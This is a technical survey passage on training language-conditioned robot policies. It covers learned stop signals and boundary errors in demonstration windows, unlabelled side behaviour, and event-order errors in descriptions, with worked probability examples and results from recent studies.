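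*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to robots that follow language instructions. A vision-language model chooses an instruction, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) acts on it until a termination condition holds. For "open the drawer", the skill could start in any state with a closed drawer and an empty gripper. Its stop probability should be 0 while the drawer is opening and 1 once it is open.

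In a labelled window, the first state is one example of where the skill can start, the actions are one example of what it does, and the last state is one example of where it ends. An error at the start of the window mainly affects which starting states the agent has practised, and this matters most when subtasks follow one another. An error at the end affects when the agent learns to stop.

*NBDI* (2025) extracts skills from demonstrations without task labels or annotated endpoints. It ends each skill at a novel combination of state and action, where the agent still has several plausible ways to continue. But a user who asks for an open drawer needs the skill to end when the drawer is open, whether or not that state is novel.

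### From window ends to stop labels

The simplest way to learn $\beta$ is to label the last frame of each window "stop" and every earlier frame "continue". The network gets a second output, often called a completion head, and learns to predict these labels. As with the mixture of cloned actions, the best-fitting probability is the share of examples in each state:

$$\beta^*(o, l) = \frac{n_{\text{stop}}(o,l)}{n_{\text{stop}}(o,l) + n_{\text{continue}}(o,l)}.$$

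Suppose a dataset has 100 windows labelled "open the drawer". In 70 of them the drawer ends fully open, but the other 30 end too early, with the drawer half open. All 100 reach the half-open state and 30 end there, so the learned stop probability in that state is 0.3. Only the 70 complete windows reach the fully open state, and they all end there, so its stop probability is 1.

With a threshold of 0.5 on these probabilities, the robot ignores the 0.3 and always opens the drawer fully. If it instead stops at random with the learned probability, it leaves the drawer half open in 30% of attempts. The next table compares this case with three others, assuming that the robot checks once in each state whether to stop.

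| Where the 100 windows end | Stop probability, half open | Stop probability, fully open | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.95 | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fully open | 0 | 1 | Fully open | Fully open | Fully open |
| 30 half open, 70 fully open | 0.3 | 1 | Fully open | Fully open | 30% stop half open |
| 60 half open, 40 fully open | 0.6 | 1 | Half open | Fully open | 60% stop half open |
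| 70 fully open, 30 during the reach for the block | 0 | 0.7 | Fully open | During the reach | 30% continue into the reach |

Truncated windows have no effect while their share is below the threshold, but once it passes the threshold, the robot stops early every time. Raising the threshold protects against early stops but makes late ones more likely. In the last row, the robot with a threshold of 0.95 passes the correct end because only 70% of the windows stop there. Past that point, the only examples come from the 30 late windows, so the robot stops where they do.

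Repeated checks make sampling riskier. If the robot makes $n$ independent checks while the drawer looks half open, each with a stop probability of 0.3, the chance that it stops there is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^n.$$

This is 66% for three checks and 97% for ten. A robot that moves more slowly than the demonstrator, or pauses with the drawer half open, could therefore stop early far more often than we would expect from the data.

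The chance of stopping also depends on how many frames are labelled "stop". If each of the 100 recordings shows the half-open drawer for three frames, and the 30 truncated windows end on the third, there are 30 stop labels among 300 frames. The learned probability of stopping is then 0.1 per check, which gives a 27% chance of stopping over three checks, close to the 30% in the data. Labelling all three frames as "stop" in the truncated windows would raise the probability to 0.3 per check and the chance of stopping over three checks to 66%.

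With a threshold, repeated checks have no effect as long as the estimate stays at 0.3. But a real network's estimates fluctuate, so each check gives one another chance to cross the threshold by accident. Requiring several positive checks in a row reduces this risk but delays the stop.

### Too early, too late and into the next action

An agent stops too early if it signals completion before the action is complete, and too late if it signals afterward or never. Carrying on into the next action is a separate problem. A late stop only gives the agent extra time, and the actions it has learned determine whether it waits or starts something else.

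| Boundary error | Agent with a learned stop signal | Agent without one |
|---|---|---|
| Window ends before the action does | Stops too early if enough windows end there | Has fewer examples of finishing the action |
| Window ends late, after a pause | Stops too late, but waits | Waits |
| Window ends late, during the next action | Stops too late and carries on into the next action | Carries on into the next action |
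| One description covers two actions but names only the first | Completes both before stopping | Completes both |
| Two windows split one action and have the same description | May stop halfway | Behaves much as if the action were whole |

Splitting an action in half can teach an agent to stop too early. Suppose "pick up the block" labels seconds 4 to 5.5 and seconds 5.5 to 7 of the desk recording. The cloning loss is essentially the same as for one window from 4 to 7, because the same actions are paired with the same words. But the state at second 5.5 now has a stop label from the end of the first window and a continue label from the start of the second, so the agent learns a stop probability of about 0.5 there, before the gripper has closed on the block.

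Stopping errors also occur with exact labels. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) trained a model to output a sequence of puzzle moves followed by an end marker. On the FrozenLake puzzle, the model stopped correctly in 92.5% of cases, early in 1.3% and late in 6.0%, and never stopped in 0.2%. On a maze task, it stopped correctly in 97.0% of cases, early in 1.9% and late in 0.2%, and never stopped in 0.9%. A robot's stopping errors alone are therefore not evidence of bad boundaries.

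Stopping early can do more harm than other mistakes. *DreamFly* (2026), which presents a system for flying to a described location, points out that replanning can correct a wrong movement, but a premature stop ends the episode. The system's additional stop signal is also trained on the expert's stop actions, with no measure of whether the aircraft reached the goal. Any head trained this way has the same limitation, since it learns where demonstrators or annotators ended the action, whether or not the task was done.

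### Policies without a stop signal

Many VLAs output only movements. *SeqVLA* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a weakness of π0, a widely used VLA, when it must carry out several subtasks in order. Theoretical work on options usually assumes that every option eventually ends, as *The Termination Critic* (2019) does, but the cloning loss does not guarantee this.

One workaround is to infer completion from the robot's behaviour. *ReViP* (2026) treats a policy as declaring completion when its actions stop changing significantly, and calls this a false completion if the goal is unmet. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) instead gives its agent a separate action for reporting its final status, so the report can be compared with the actual state of the scene.

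Both approaches depend on what the policy has learned to do, and it may never have learned to stay still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes adding training examples of staying still by replacing some instructions with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random text, and making "hold still" the target action. These examples teach the policy to wait when it has no task, but not when it has just completed one.

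Most robot systems put the stopping rule outside the policy that chooses the movements:

- A step budget or timer ends the instruction after a fixed time. It needs no boundary labels, but can interrupt a slow action or leave a fast robot with time to do something else.
- An outside verifier checks whether the instruction's goal has been met, using the simulator's state, a fixed rule or a vision-language model.
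- A learned completion head predicts the end from the robot's observations, usually with labels derived from window boundaries.

Some systems combine stopping rules. The robot in *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* (2025) stops after its policy predicts two stop actions in a row. Because the robot had trouble stopping precisely, a fixed rule also forces the stop action when the target object's outline closely matches its outline in the goal image.

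The choice of rule affects what a benchmark can measure. In Lynch and Sermanet's four-stage test, the evaluation detected each success and supplied the next instruction, so a policy could score well without being able to recognise that it had finished. The high scores of policies trained on random windows therefore do not show that such windows teach stopping.

### SeqVLA, SurgeCount and SEES

Three recent systems add completion heads to vision-language-action models (VLAs). Yang and colleagues built SeqVLA to pack salad and candy with a two-armed robot. In *SurgeCount*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to place surgical sponges in a counting tray. In *SEES* (2026), a vision-language model divides long kitchen tasks into subtasks, and a completion head signals when each one is done. The system gets more practice on the subtasks that most often run out of time without a signal.

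| System | Frames labelled as complete | Rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| SeqVLA | All frames after the subtask meets its completion criteria | Probability of continuing falls below 0.2 |
| SurgeCount | Last 10 frames of each subtask | Stop signal lasts for 10 control steps |
| SEES | Target rises from 0 to 1 over 32 frames centred on the annotated end | Stop probability is at least 0.95 for three steps |

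In SeqVLA, annotators labelled each frame by whether it still contributed to the subtask. They counted a subtask as complete only when the object was in the container and the gripper had fully released it and was not touching the container. The recordings include frames in which the arm stays still after finishing, which give the network examples of completed subtasks under the original instruction.

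If annotators changed the label when the object entered the container, the head could signal completion while the gripper was still holding the object. The robot would then return to its home position, perhaps taking the object with it. The strict criteria are a sensible precaution against this. The 0.2 threshold also allows a stop only when the head's predicted probability that the subtask is over exceeds 0.8. Yang and colleagues found that a lower threshold, such as 0.1, rarely produced a stop at the right time, while a threshold that was too high often caused premature stops.

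SeqVLA eliminated failures caused by doing steps in the wrong order, whereas π0 often repeated steps or changed their order. This comparison does not isolate the value of the completion head, because SeqVLA received the correct next instruction after each stop, while π0 had to carry out the full task without separate instructions for each step. Comparing SeqVLA with a version that used a timer instead of the head would have been more informative.

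Training the head together with the action policy made its predictions less uncertain than training it afterwards. Their average entropy on the salad task was 0.76 instead of 1.35. But confident predictions can still be wrong, and a head trained on consistently misplaced boundaries would probably predict the wrong boundaries confidently.

SurgeCount's stop labels depend on how the operator divides the recording into subtasks. The labels cover the last 10 frames of each subtask. The policy receives 10 frames a second, so this is about one second if the labels use the same frame rate. For "pick up the block" in the desk recording, the label would cover seconds 6 to 7, when the gripper is lifting the block, so it would begin before the action is complete even if the boundary is exact.

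Requiring 10 consecutive stop signals partly compensates for this. If the signal begins at second 6 and the robot moves at the demonstrator's speed, the robot stops at about second 7. A slower robot could stop before it finishes the lift. If the annotated end were a second early, all the stop labels would fall before the lift. If it were a second late, they would all fall while the arm was carrying the block, and the lift would be labeled "continue".

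After each stop, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspects camera images and chooses the next skill, so it can detect a failed grasp and order another attempt. The robot needed this ability because it succeeded in only 53.6% of direct grasps of a visible thread and 32.7% of grasps of a thread exposed by the other arm.

| System | Correctly filled slots | Complete procedures |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 27 of 60 | 3 of 20 |
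| π0.5, which chooses its subtask again before each chunk | 15 of 60 | 2 of 20 |
| SurgeCount with a minimal prompt | 29 of 60 | 5 of 20 |
| SurgeCount with the full prompt | 47 of 60 | 12 of 20 |

π0.5 changed its predicted subtask an average of 18.2 times per trial, often switching back and forth between lifting a sponge with the left arm and returning that arm. SurgeCount keeps the same subtask until its stop signal or a one-minute time limit. Kim, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the benefit of this commitment. The minimal-prompt result suggests that the benefit may be small on its own. That version had the same completion head but filled only two more slots than π0, so most of the full system's advantage depended on detailed instructions for ordering, checking and recovering from failures.

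**SEES.** A gradual target avoids treating one frame as unfinished and the next as complete. If $c$ is the annotated completion frame, the target at frame $u$ is

$$y(u) = \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{u - c + 16}{32}\right)\right).$$

It equals 0.5 at the annotated end, so moving that end by 10 frames moves the whole ramp by 10 frames. A head that matched the target exactly would first reach 0.95 about 15 frames after the annotated end. But *SEES* also gives positive labels a weight $w$ between 1 and 50 in the loss, which changes the best-fitting output to

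$$p = \frac{wy}{wy + 1 - y}.$$

With $w = 50$, this reaches 0.95 seven frames before the annotated end. Changing the weight could therefore move the start of the stop signal by about 22 frames even if the boundaries stay the same. Adjusting the threshold or the weight might correct a constant boundary error, but it would not make inconsistent boundaries agree.

In a test on 243 subtask attempts in simulation, the head's average timing error was 10.8 control steps, compared with 112.6 for Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model that checked the images after each chunk of actions. False successes were also less common with the head, at 3.3% compared with 17.7%. The simulator's own success check controlled when the robot moved on, so the head's mistakes did not affect later subtasks.

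Better timing did not immediately improve task performance. Before any reinforcement learning, *SEES* compared ordinary policies with versions that received one subtask at a time and used the completion head. On long tasks from the training set, success fell from 10.2% to 9.5% for one VLA and from 20.4% to 17.6% for another. On unseen tasks, it rose from 3.5% to 4.7% for the first but fell from 6.0% to 4.2% for the second. The paper suggests that success fell because many of the subtask instructions had no separate counterpart in the policies' training data, and that the extra stopping decisions may also have contributed. Three rounds of further training raised both policies above their original scores on both sets of tasks.

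### Orchestra's progress evaluator

A network can predict how much of a subtask is done, rather than only whether it is complete. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, do this in Orchestra, a system that divides a long instruction into subtasks and gives them to a VLA one at a time. A separate progress evaluator takes the current instruction and recent images and outputs one of 11 levels of progress. When it outputs the last level, Orchestra discards its pending movements and starts the next subtask.

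The training labels come only from a frame's position in its window. For a window that starts at frame $a$ and ends just before frame $e$, progress at frame $u$ is

$$\rho(u) = 1 - \frac{e - 1 - u}{e - a}.$$

Wen and colleagues divide progress from 0 to 1 into 11 equal parts, so the last 10 frames of a 110-frame window have the final label. This makes the evaluator sensitive to the annotated end time. If the annotation for "pick up the block" ended at second 6, the final label would cover roughly the last fifth of a second before then, and Orchestra could move on without lifting the block. If it ended at second 8, the completed lift at second 7 would have a progress label of about 75%.

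In 500 test cases, Wen and colleagues compared the evaluator's decisions with the simulator's exact record of completion.

| Stop signal | On time | Early | False switch at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-or-not classifier | 55.4% | 1.2% | 43.4% |
| Progress evaluator, current image only | 77.0% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
| Progress evaluator, six images | 96.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

The classifier and the progress evaluator used the same final frames as examples of completion but produced different results, so stopping errors depend on the form of the labels as well as on the boundary. Recent images help because a single image of a half-open drawer does not show whether it is still moving.

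Replacing the six-image evaluator with the simulator's exact signal raised the average number of consecutive subtasks completed only from 7.350 to 7.374, on sequences of 6 to 18 subtasks. Stopping errors were therefore not the main obstacle once the signal was this accurate. Among 65 failures on a physical robot, Wen and colleagues attributed 87.7% to errors in executing movements and 6.1% to errors in estimating progress. In one progress-estimation failure, the robot had already placed some bread, but the evaluator did not detect this in time to start the next subtask.

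These results come from unusually favourable boundaries. Wen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both collected demonstrations one subtask at a time, and the SurgeCount operators marked subtasks during recording. *SEES* used either the last frame of a single-subtask demonstration or a recorded completion boundary. None of the four studies deliberately moved the boundaries and retrained the head, so they do not show how well the head would work with the much less accurate machine labels that Wei and colleagues measured.

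### How much stopping error a robot can tolerate

Hu and colleagues compared three stopping rules while keeping the rest of a simulated robot system the same. The first was a timer that returned control to the vision-language model every eight seconds. The second had that model estimate how long each instruction would take. The third was a success detector, which had access to the simulator's state as well as the images. Each figure below averages five tasks with 200 trials per task.

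| Stopping rule | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-second timer | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Estimated duration | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |

The estimated duration did worst in every column, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting how long a VLA will take. The rule made little difference on short tasks, where the robot seldom needs a second instruction.

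The detector's advantage over the timer is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate comparison of memory settings, what should be the same eight-second timer setup scored 58.2% on long tasks, slightly above the detector's 57.4%. The detector's score on indirect instructions, 80.9%, is also identical, including the standard error, to the one reported for a system with several other improvements, so one of the two may be a copying error.

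A timer can work reasonably well because, after an early interruption, the vision-language model looks at the scene again and can repeat the instruction if the drawer is still half open. Orchestra's stop signal, by contrast, marks the subtask as complete and moves to the next item in a fixed plan. Hu and colleagues found that very long timers made the robot run out of time on tasks with several steps, and they recommend intervals of four to eight seconds.

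To test tolerance for error, Hu and colleagues randomly corrupted the detector's answers with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. They tested false positives, which report completion too soon, separately from false negatives, which miss it. At 10%, neither reduced success, and performance rose slightly. At higher rates, false positives severely reduced success, probably because the vision-language model moved on after false reports of success. False negatives had a more moderate effect.

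The 10% result is surprisingly good. If the detector checked five times during an unfinished action, independent errors at that rate would stop the action early 41% of the time. Being able to inspect the scene and repeat an instruction may explain why the errors did so little harm.

Independent errors also make false negatives look less harmful than they would be in practice. When errors are independent, a detector with a 50% error rate has only about a 6% chance of missing completion four times in a row. Hu and colleagues note that a real detector may make the same mistake on successive images, leaving the robot stuck on a completed instruction for much longer.

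Boundary errors are likely to produce this kind of repeated mistake. If most windows for "pick up the block" end when the gripper closes, a completion head will learn to stop there on nearly every attempt. Repeating the instruction would not help, because the head would classify the closed gripper as complete again.

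## Behaviour inside the window that the description leaves out

A window can start and end at the right moments and still contain behaviour that its description omits. The case for worrying about this side behaviour is a short argument:

1. A description names only part of what the agent did.
2. Behaviour cloning copies every action in the window, named or not.
3. Behaviour that regularly accompanies a description therefore becomes part of what the instruction means to the agent.

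Suppose a dataset has 100 windows with the description "put the block in the drawer". In 60 of them, the operator pushes the drawer shut with the back of the gripper while withdrawing the gripper. In the other 40, the operator withdraws the gripper and leaves the drawer open. Li and colleagues define placing to include withdrawing the gripper, so the push happens during the named action and moving a boundary would not remove it.

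All 100 windows pass through the same state, with the block released and the gripper still inside the drawer. The best-fitting policy there is the mixture

$$\pi^*(a \mid o, l) = 0.6\, p_{\text{close}}(a \mid o) + 0.4\, p_{\text{leave open}}(a \mid o).$$

A robot that samples from this mixture closes the drawer in about 60% of attempts. Closing it is a problem if the user has a second block to put away. Every window with this description began with an open drawer, so there are no examples of how to follow the instruction when the drawer starts closed.

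The 60% figure depends on what happens in the other 40 windows. If they ended when the gripper released the block, they would contain no examples of leaving the drawer open, and the policy would close it almost every time. The policy would also do this if it always took the most likely action instead of sampling.

### What people and models leave out

There is good evidence that descriptions are selective, often on purpose. Lynch and Sermanet told annotators to describe only the main actions because they expected users to say "open the drawer", not to explain how far to move the hand before grasping the handle. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter prompt for a model that labels behaviour in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. The prompt forbids any mention of moving or exploring, so if the agent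 wanders about and then chops down a tree, the label can mention only the wood.

Repeated labels also leave out whatever differs between the episodes that share them. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a robot dataset with 104 distinct instructions for 39,350 episodes, an average of about 378 per instruction.

Descriptions of the same event also differ in which details they include. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer compared a passenger's directions with those from Google Maps for the same 87 driving manoeuvres. Google Maps named the road in 93.1% of the manoeuvres, and the passenger did so in 1.1%. The passenger never gave a distance, but used words such as "here" or "now" in 43.7% of them. The study had only one passenger, who spoke before each manoeuvre, so descriptions given in hindsight may leave out different details.

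People tend to omit what they take for granted. An annotator who assumes that drawers should end up closed may not mention that the operator pushed one shut, so the most regular side behaviours could be the least likely to be described. A user who shares that assumption probably wants the drawer closed too, but the omission does harm when the user wants something different from what the operator habitually did.

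### Accidents and habits

The argument is weaker where it infers that a policy trained to copy every action will repeat the side behaviour, because varied data can make accidents rare. If the operator bumps the drawer in one window out of 100, a policy that samples its actions will repeat the bump about 1% of the time, and one that always takes the most likely action will probably never repeat it.

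Habits are different, because adding more recordings from the same operators leaves the proportions unchanged. *PerturBot* makes this argument about a gripper that closes on nothing and lifts anyway. In successful demonstrations, a lift always follows the closing of the gripper, so nothing in them trains the policy to check whether it is holding anything. A version of π0.5 trained on ordinary demonstrations failed 82% of 50 trials designed to provoke this mistake.

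A literature search found no experiment that deliberately left a known behaviour out of the descriptions and measured how often the policy then repeated it. The closest test is in *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which trained three policies on recordings of a robot taking bread from a bowl and putting it in a pot, the left side of a toaster or the right side. Each target had 46 demonstrations, and all 138 had the same text.

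The targets had equal shares of the data, but each policy chose some targets more often than others, and the policies differed in which targets they favoured. A policy trained on the drawer windows might therefore close the drawer noticeably more or less than 60% of the time. Zou and colleagues did not train a version whose text named the target, so their test shows that the policies filled in the missing detail but does not measure how much a fuller description would have helped.

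### Necessary steps and visual cues

A description doesn't need to mention behaviour that the described action requires. For example, the arm has to carry the block over the drawer's front edge to put it in the drawer. The walking that the Crafter labels omit is often necessary in the same way, and labelling rules that absorb transitions into neighbouring segments also rely on this idea. One test is whether the robot could have done what the description says, from the same starting state, without the extra behaviour. Reaching into the drawer is necessary by this test, but closing it is not, because the robot could have put the block away and left the drawer open.

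A policy can also err because it has learned to rely on a misleading visual cue, even if the description omits nothing. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to grasp a named object from a table with five regions. Each object appeared in only three regions during training. The next table compares those object-region pairings with the ones held back.

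| | Pairings seen in training | New pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the named object | 44% | 0% |
| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |
| Ended within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |

The policy could still grasp things, but it had learned where each object usually was instead of what its name referred to. The instruction "grasp the [object]" already described the whole task, so a longer description of the movement would not have fixed this. More data of the same kind may not fix such problems either. When Emukpere and colleagues placed the objects at random across the whole table, SmolVLA succeeded in only 2% of attempts, even after training on 100,000 demonstrations.

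The three cases need different responses:

| Problem or behaviour | Example | What the training data should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Side behaviour | The gripper pushes the drawer shut as it withdraws | Examples of leaving the drawer open, and words that tell the two apart |
| Necessary step | The arm carries the block over the drawer's front edge | The same step, which needs no separate mention |
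| Misleading visual cue | The robot reaches to the right because the block was always there | Recordings with the block in other places |

### What robots do with no instruction

The scene may also prompt a robot to do something that nobody requested. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, published in October 2026, tested six robot policies tuned on LIBERO, using the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which share one simulated kitchen. Each policy received an empty instruction in 200 starting scenes and could act for up to 300 steps. After every step, the simulator checked whether any of the ten tasks was complete.

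All six policies started moving in every episode. Five of them completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

| Policy | Success with the original instruction | Completed any task with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, tuned for the study | 92.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's tuned version | 96.0% | 43.5% |
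| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% |

SmolVLA rarely finished a task, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 episodes. The other policies each favoured one or two tasks, and they favoured the same ones whether the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx".

These results could occur even if every description in the training data were complete and correctly timed, so they are not evidence of labelling errors. Each demonstration pairs a task instruction with someone carrying out that task, and some data pipelines remove the steps in which the robot stays still. The policy therefore has no examples of waiting, and when the instruction gives no guidance, it does something familiar from the scene. The version of GR00T tuned for the study had 20 demonstrations of each task, so the tuning data did not favour any of them, but the model still most often put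 the wine bottle on the rack or turned on the stove.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gives a similar explanation for policies that carry out a well-practised task when the instruction names a new one. Demonstrations in a fixed scene often cover only a few of the possible tasks, which encourages policies to choose what to do based on the image alone.

If a robot closes the drawer unasked, a natural check is to put it in the same state and give it a different instruction. A familiar command may override behaviour driven by the scene. When the two GR00T policies were given the instruction for another task in the scene, they completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. A side behaviour attached to "put the block in the drawer" should instead appear mainly with that instruction. The check is less reliable with unfamiliar commands, because the same policies completed some other task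 in 61% and 73% of episodes when given impossible ones, such as "eat the cream cheese".

### Fuller descriptions

The obvious remedy for side behaviour is to mention it. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, offer a way to think about when this should work. They expect a policy to use language when the instruction $l$ adds information about the action $a$ that the observation $o$ does not already give. The measure is the conditional mutual information

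$$I(a; l \mid o) = H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid l, o),$$

where $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. For the choice between closing the drawer and leaving it open, one description for all 100 windows gives no information. If 60 descriptions add "and close it" and 40 add "and leave it open", the words settle the choice and provide

$$-0.6 \log_2 0.6 - 0.4 \log_2 0.4 \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}.$$

If the operator closed the drawer in 99 of the 100 windows, the same wording would provide only 0.08 bits, and it would provide none if the operator closed it every time. A fuller description therefore helps most when the recordings already contain both outcomes. *PerturBot*'s results fit this. Detailed captions raised success at picking up and placing objects from 42% to 54%, though with wide confidence intervals. The rate of lifting an empty gripper fell only from 82% to 78%.

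Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, tested fuller descriptions more broadly. A vision-language model wrote four captions for each segment, one each on the movement, the scene, the arm's posture and the purpose of the step. A second model learned to supply a suitable caption while the robot worked. This raised success on RoboCasa 365 by five percentage points over short task labels. On another simulated benchmark, short labels averaged 44%, while each kind of caption used alone averaged between 44% and 48%. No kind was best for every task. The tests measured task success but did not count unrequested actions. The captions were limited to two sentences, so they still had to leave things out.

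Longer text can be harder to learn from. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026), verbose labels helped a diffusion policy no more than labels with shuffled meanings on a simulated box-closing task, which the paper attributes to the verbose labels' greater complexity. Nested labels may include a short version, but each level can still omit the push on the drawer.

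The short command also remains ambiguous even with fuller descriptions in training. If some windows keep the original wording, an agent told to "put the block in the drawer" may still close the drawer 60% of the time. A user who wants the drawer left open has to know to add "and leave it open".

Another option is to describe how well the robot performed. *π0.7* (2026) adds each episode's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and human annotations of mistakes to the training input, so that users can later ask for fast, careful work without mistakes. These labels could distinguish a clean placement from one in which the elbow bumps the drawer. They are less useful for deliberate behaviour such as closing the drawer, which is a mistake only if the user wanted it open.

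### Examples of waiting and of alternatives

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* also measured the effect of its training examples of holding still. When these examples made up 15% of the samples, GR00T policies from three training runs completed no tasks and almost never touched anything in 1,800 episodes with an empty, neutral or nonsense instruction. Their success rate on the original instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%.

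But the arm often drifted. If staying still means touching nothing and moving less than 5 cm, one run stayed still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, depending on the input, and another in only 1% to 57%. The policies had learned to recognise an empty request, but they did not reliably do only what a request asked. When the instruction named an object that was not there, all three runs still completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes.

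Telling a policy not to do something may not work. Putting "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of the six policies from moving, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than without it. SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The study tested only one wording, but "do not close the drawer" could fail in the same way if the training data contain no similar instructions.

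Contrasting examples address the cause more directly because they show different actions for different words in the same state. Glossop and colleagues generated such examples from existing recordings. At points where the robot could have done something else, a vision-language model proposed an alternative instruction and a simple command, and a separate policy produced a short movement to match. On a physical robot arm, training with these examples added roughly doubled success when distracting objects were present but made little difference when they were absent. The method also helped a wheeled robot follow navigation instructions, even though human judges rated only about 70% of the alternative labels and 60% of the descriptions of the original behaviour in the navigation data as accurate.

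This method might not catch the push on the drawer, because it adds alternatives at the boundaries between short segments and the push happens in the middle of one. Recorded alternatives can cover such cases if somebody collects them. *PerturBot* added random movements and failed attempts, with new descriptions of what each segment showed, and failures in the empty-gripper trials fell from 82% to 44%. Operators would need to leave the drawer open in some recordings, and annotators would need to mention that it was open.

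## Events described in the wrong order

A description can mention everything that happened in its window and still get the order wrong. In the last five seconds of the desk recording, the robot puts the block in the drawer and then closes it. The table gives five descriptions of those seconds.

| Description | Mentioned first | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "It put the block in the drawer, then closed the drawer" | Putting | Yes |
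| "Before closing the drawer, it put the block in" | Closing | Yes |
| "It closed the drawer after putting the block in" | Closing | Yes |
| "It closed the drawer, then put the block in" | Closing | No |
| "It put the block in after closing the drawer" | Putting | No |

The second and third descriptions are true even though they mention closing first. The last mentions the events in the order they occurred but is false. The difference is entirely in the words "before", "after" and "then". A learner that recognises both events but ignores these words will treat the second and third descriptions like the fourth. If 20 of 100 true descriptions mention the later event first, this learner is no better off than one that understands the words but receives 20 false descriptions.

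In SCAN, a dataset of written commands paired with action sequences, some commands mention actions out of order. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) describes its 20,910 commands, which are built from short phrases that can be joined by "and" or "after". "Jump opposite left after walk twice" means walking twice, turning left twice and then jumping. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) point out in *Jump to better conclusions* that only the rule for "after" requires reordering whole phrases. A small recurrent network learned this rule from plentiful, correct examples and scored 100% on a random sample of held-out commands. When training showed "jump" only on its own, the network's accuracy fell to 12.5% on commands that combined "jump" with other words.

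Bastings and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to write a command for a given action sequence. Writing a hindsight description is the same kind of task, and it has more than one right answer. For example, "walk and jump" and "jump after walk" both describe walking and then jumping. The researchers therefore counted a command as correct if carrying it out would reproduce the original actions. The same rule would suit hindsight descriptions, because it accepts any true wording and rejects a false order.

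### What reversed labels teach

The harm from describing events in the wrong order depends on whether the robot could have acted in that order. A block can't go into a closed drawer, so every recording that starts with the drawer closed shows the robot opening it before putting the block in, and the policy learns to do the same regardless of the descriptions. The robot's body can also determine the order. A one-armed robot holding the block would struggle to open the drawer, but a two-armed robot could pick up the block first.

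Now suppose the robot has to put an apple and an orange in a basket, and either can go first. While both are on the table, only the instruction determines which one to pick up. If 20% of the windows labelled "apple, then orange" show the orange going first, the best-fitting policy given that instruction starts with the orange with probability 0.2. If it samples its actions and commits to one fruit at the start, it will reverse the order in 20% of attempts. If it always takes the most likely action, it will follow the instruction every time, unless more than half of the windows are reversed, in which case it will get the order wrong every time.

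The loss of information is larger than the 20% suggests. By the measure that Glossop and colleagues use, correct descriptions of two equally common orders provide one bit about which fruit goes first. With 20% of them reversed, they provide

$$1 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

Training therefore does much less to teach a real network what the order words mean, even if the network's most likely action is still the right one.

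These figures also assume that the two orders are equally common. Let $r$ be the share of recordings in which the apple goes first, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a description reverses the true order. Among windows labelled "orange, then apple", the share that really show the apple first is

$$\frac{\varepsilon r}{\varepsilon r + (1-\varepsilon)(1-r)}.$$

The table compares an operator with no preference to one who starts with the apple in 80% of recordings.

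| Reversal rate | No preference: either label wrong | Apple usually first: "apple, then orange" wrong | Apple usually first: "orange, then apple" wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 31% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 63% |

Once the reversal rate exceeds $1 - r$, the share of recordings that show the rarer order, the label for that order is wrong more than half the time. With this operator, a 20% reversal rate is enough to make "orange, then apple" useless as an instruction, while "apple, then orange" still works nearly every time.

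Errors that always favour the usual order have a different effect. If an annotator writes "apple, then orange" for every recording, that label is wrong 20% of the time, and the policy has no examples of the instruction for the rarer order.

### Why tests can miss the error

If every test starts with a closed drawer, a policy trained entirely on reversed descriptions can still open it first and pass. Scoring can also miss a reversal when the steps can be done in either order, because a check that both fruits are in the basket gives the same result either way. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, two policies' success rates fell only slightly on most LIBERO suites when the instruction named the wrong object, which suggests that tests can miss such errors in practice.

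A useful test has to prevent a policy from inferring the correct action from the scene alone. *LA4VLA* does this for goals by using the same starting scene whichever button, shelf position or grid cell the instruction names. *DIVA* (2026) includes a task where order also matters, with instructions to press three coloured buttons in a stated sequence. A policy that pressed each button once in random order would be right one time in six.

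Giving a robot each step separately makes a test of order easier. *APT* (2026) tested a robot on two tasks, storing items in a box and a pick-and-place task, with half of the trials in each order. The robot received one instruction at a time, so it didn't have to understand "then". When a single instruction contained both tasks, the comparison policy typically kept putting objects in the box and never moved on to the other task. The policy had started with the right task, but this failure can look like a misunderstanding of the order.

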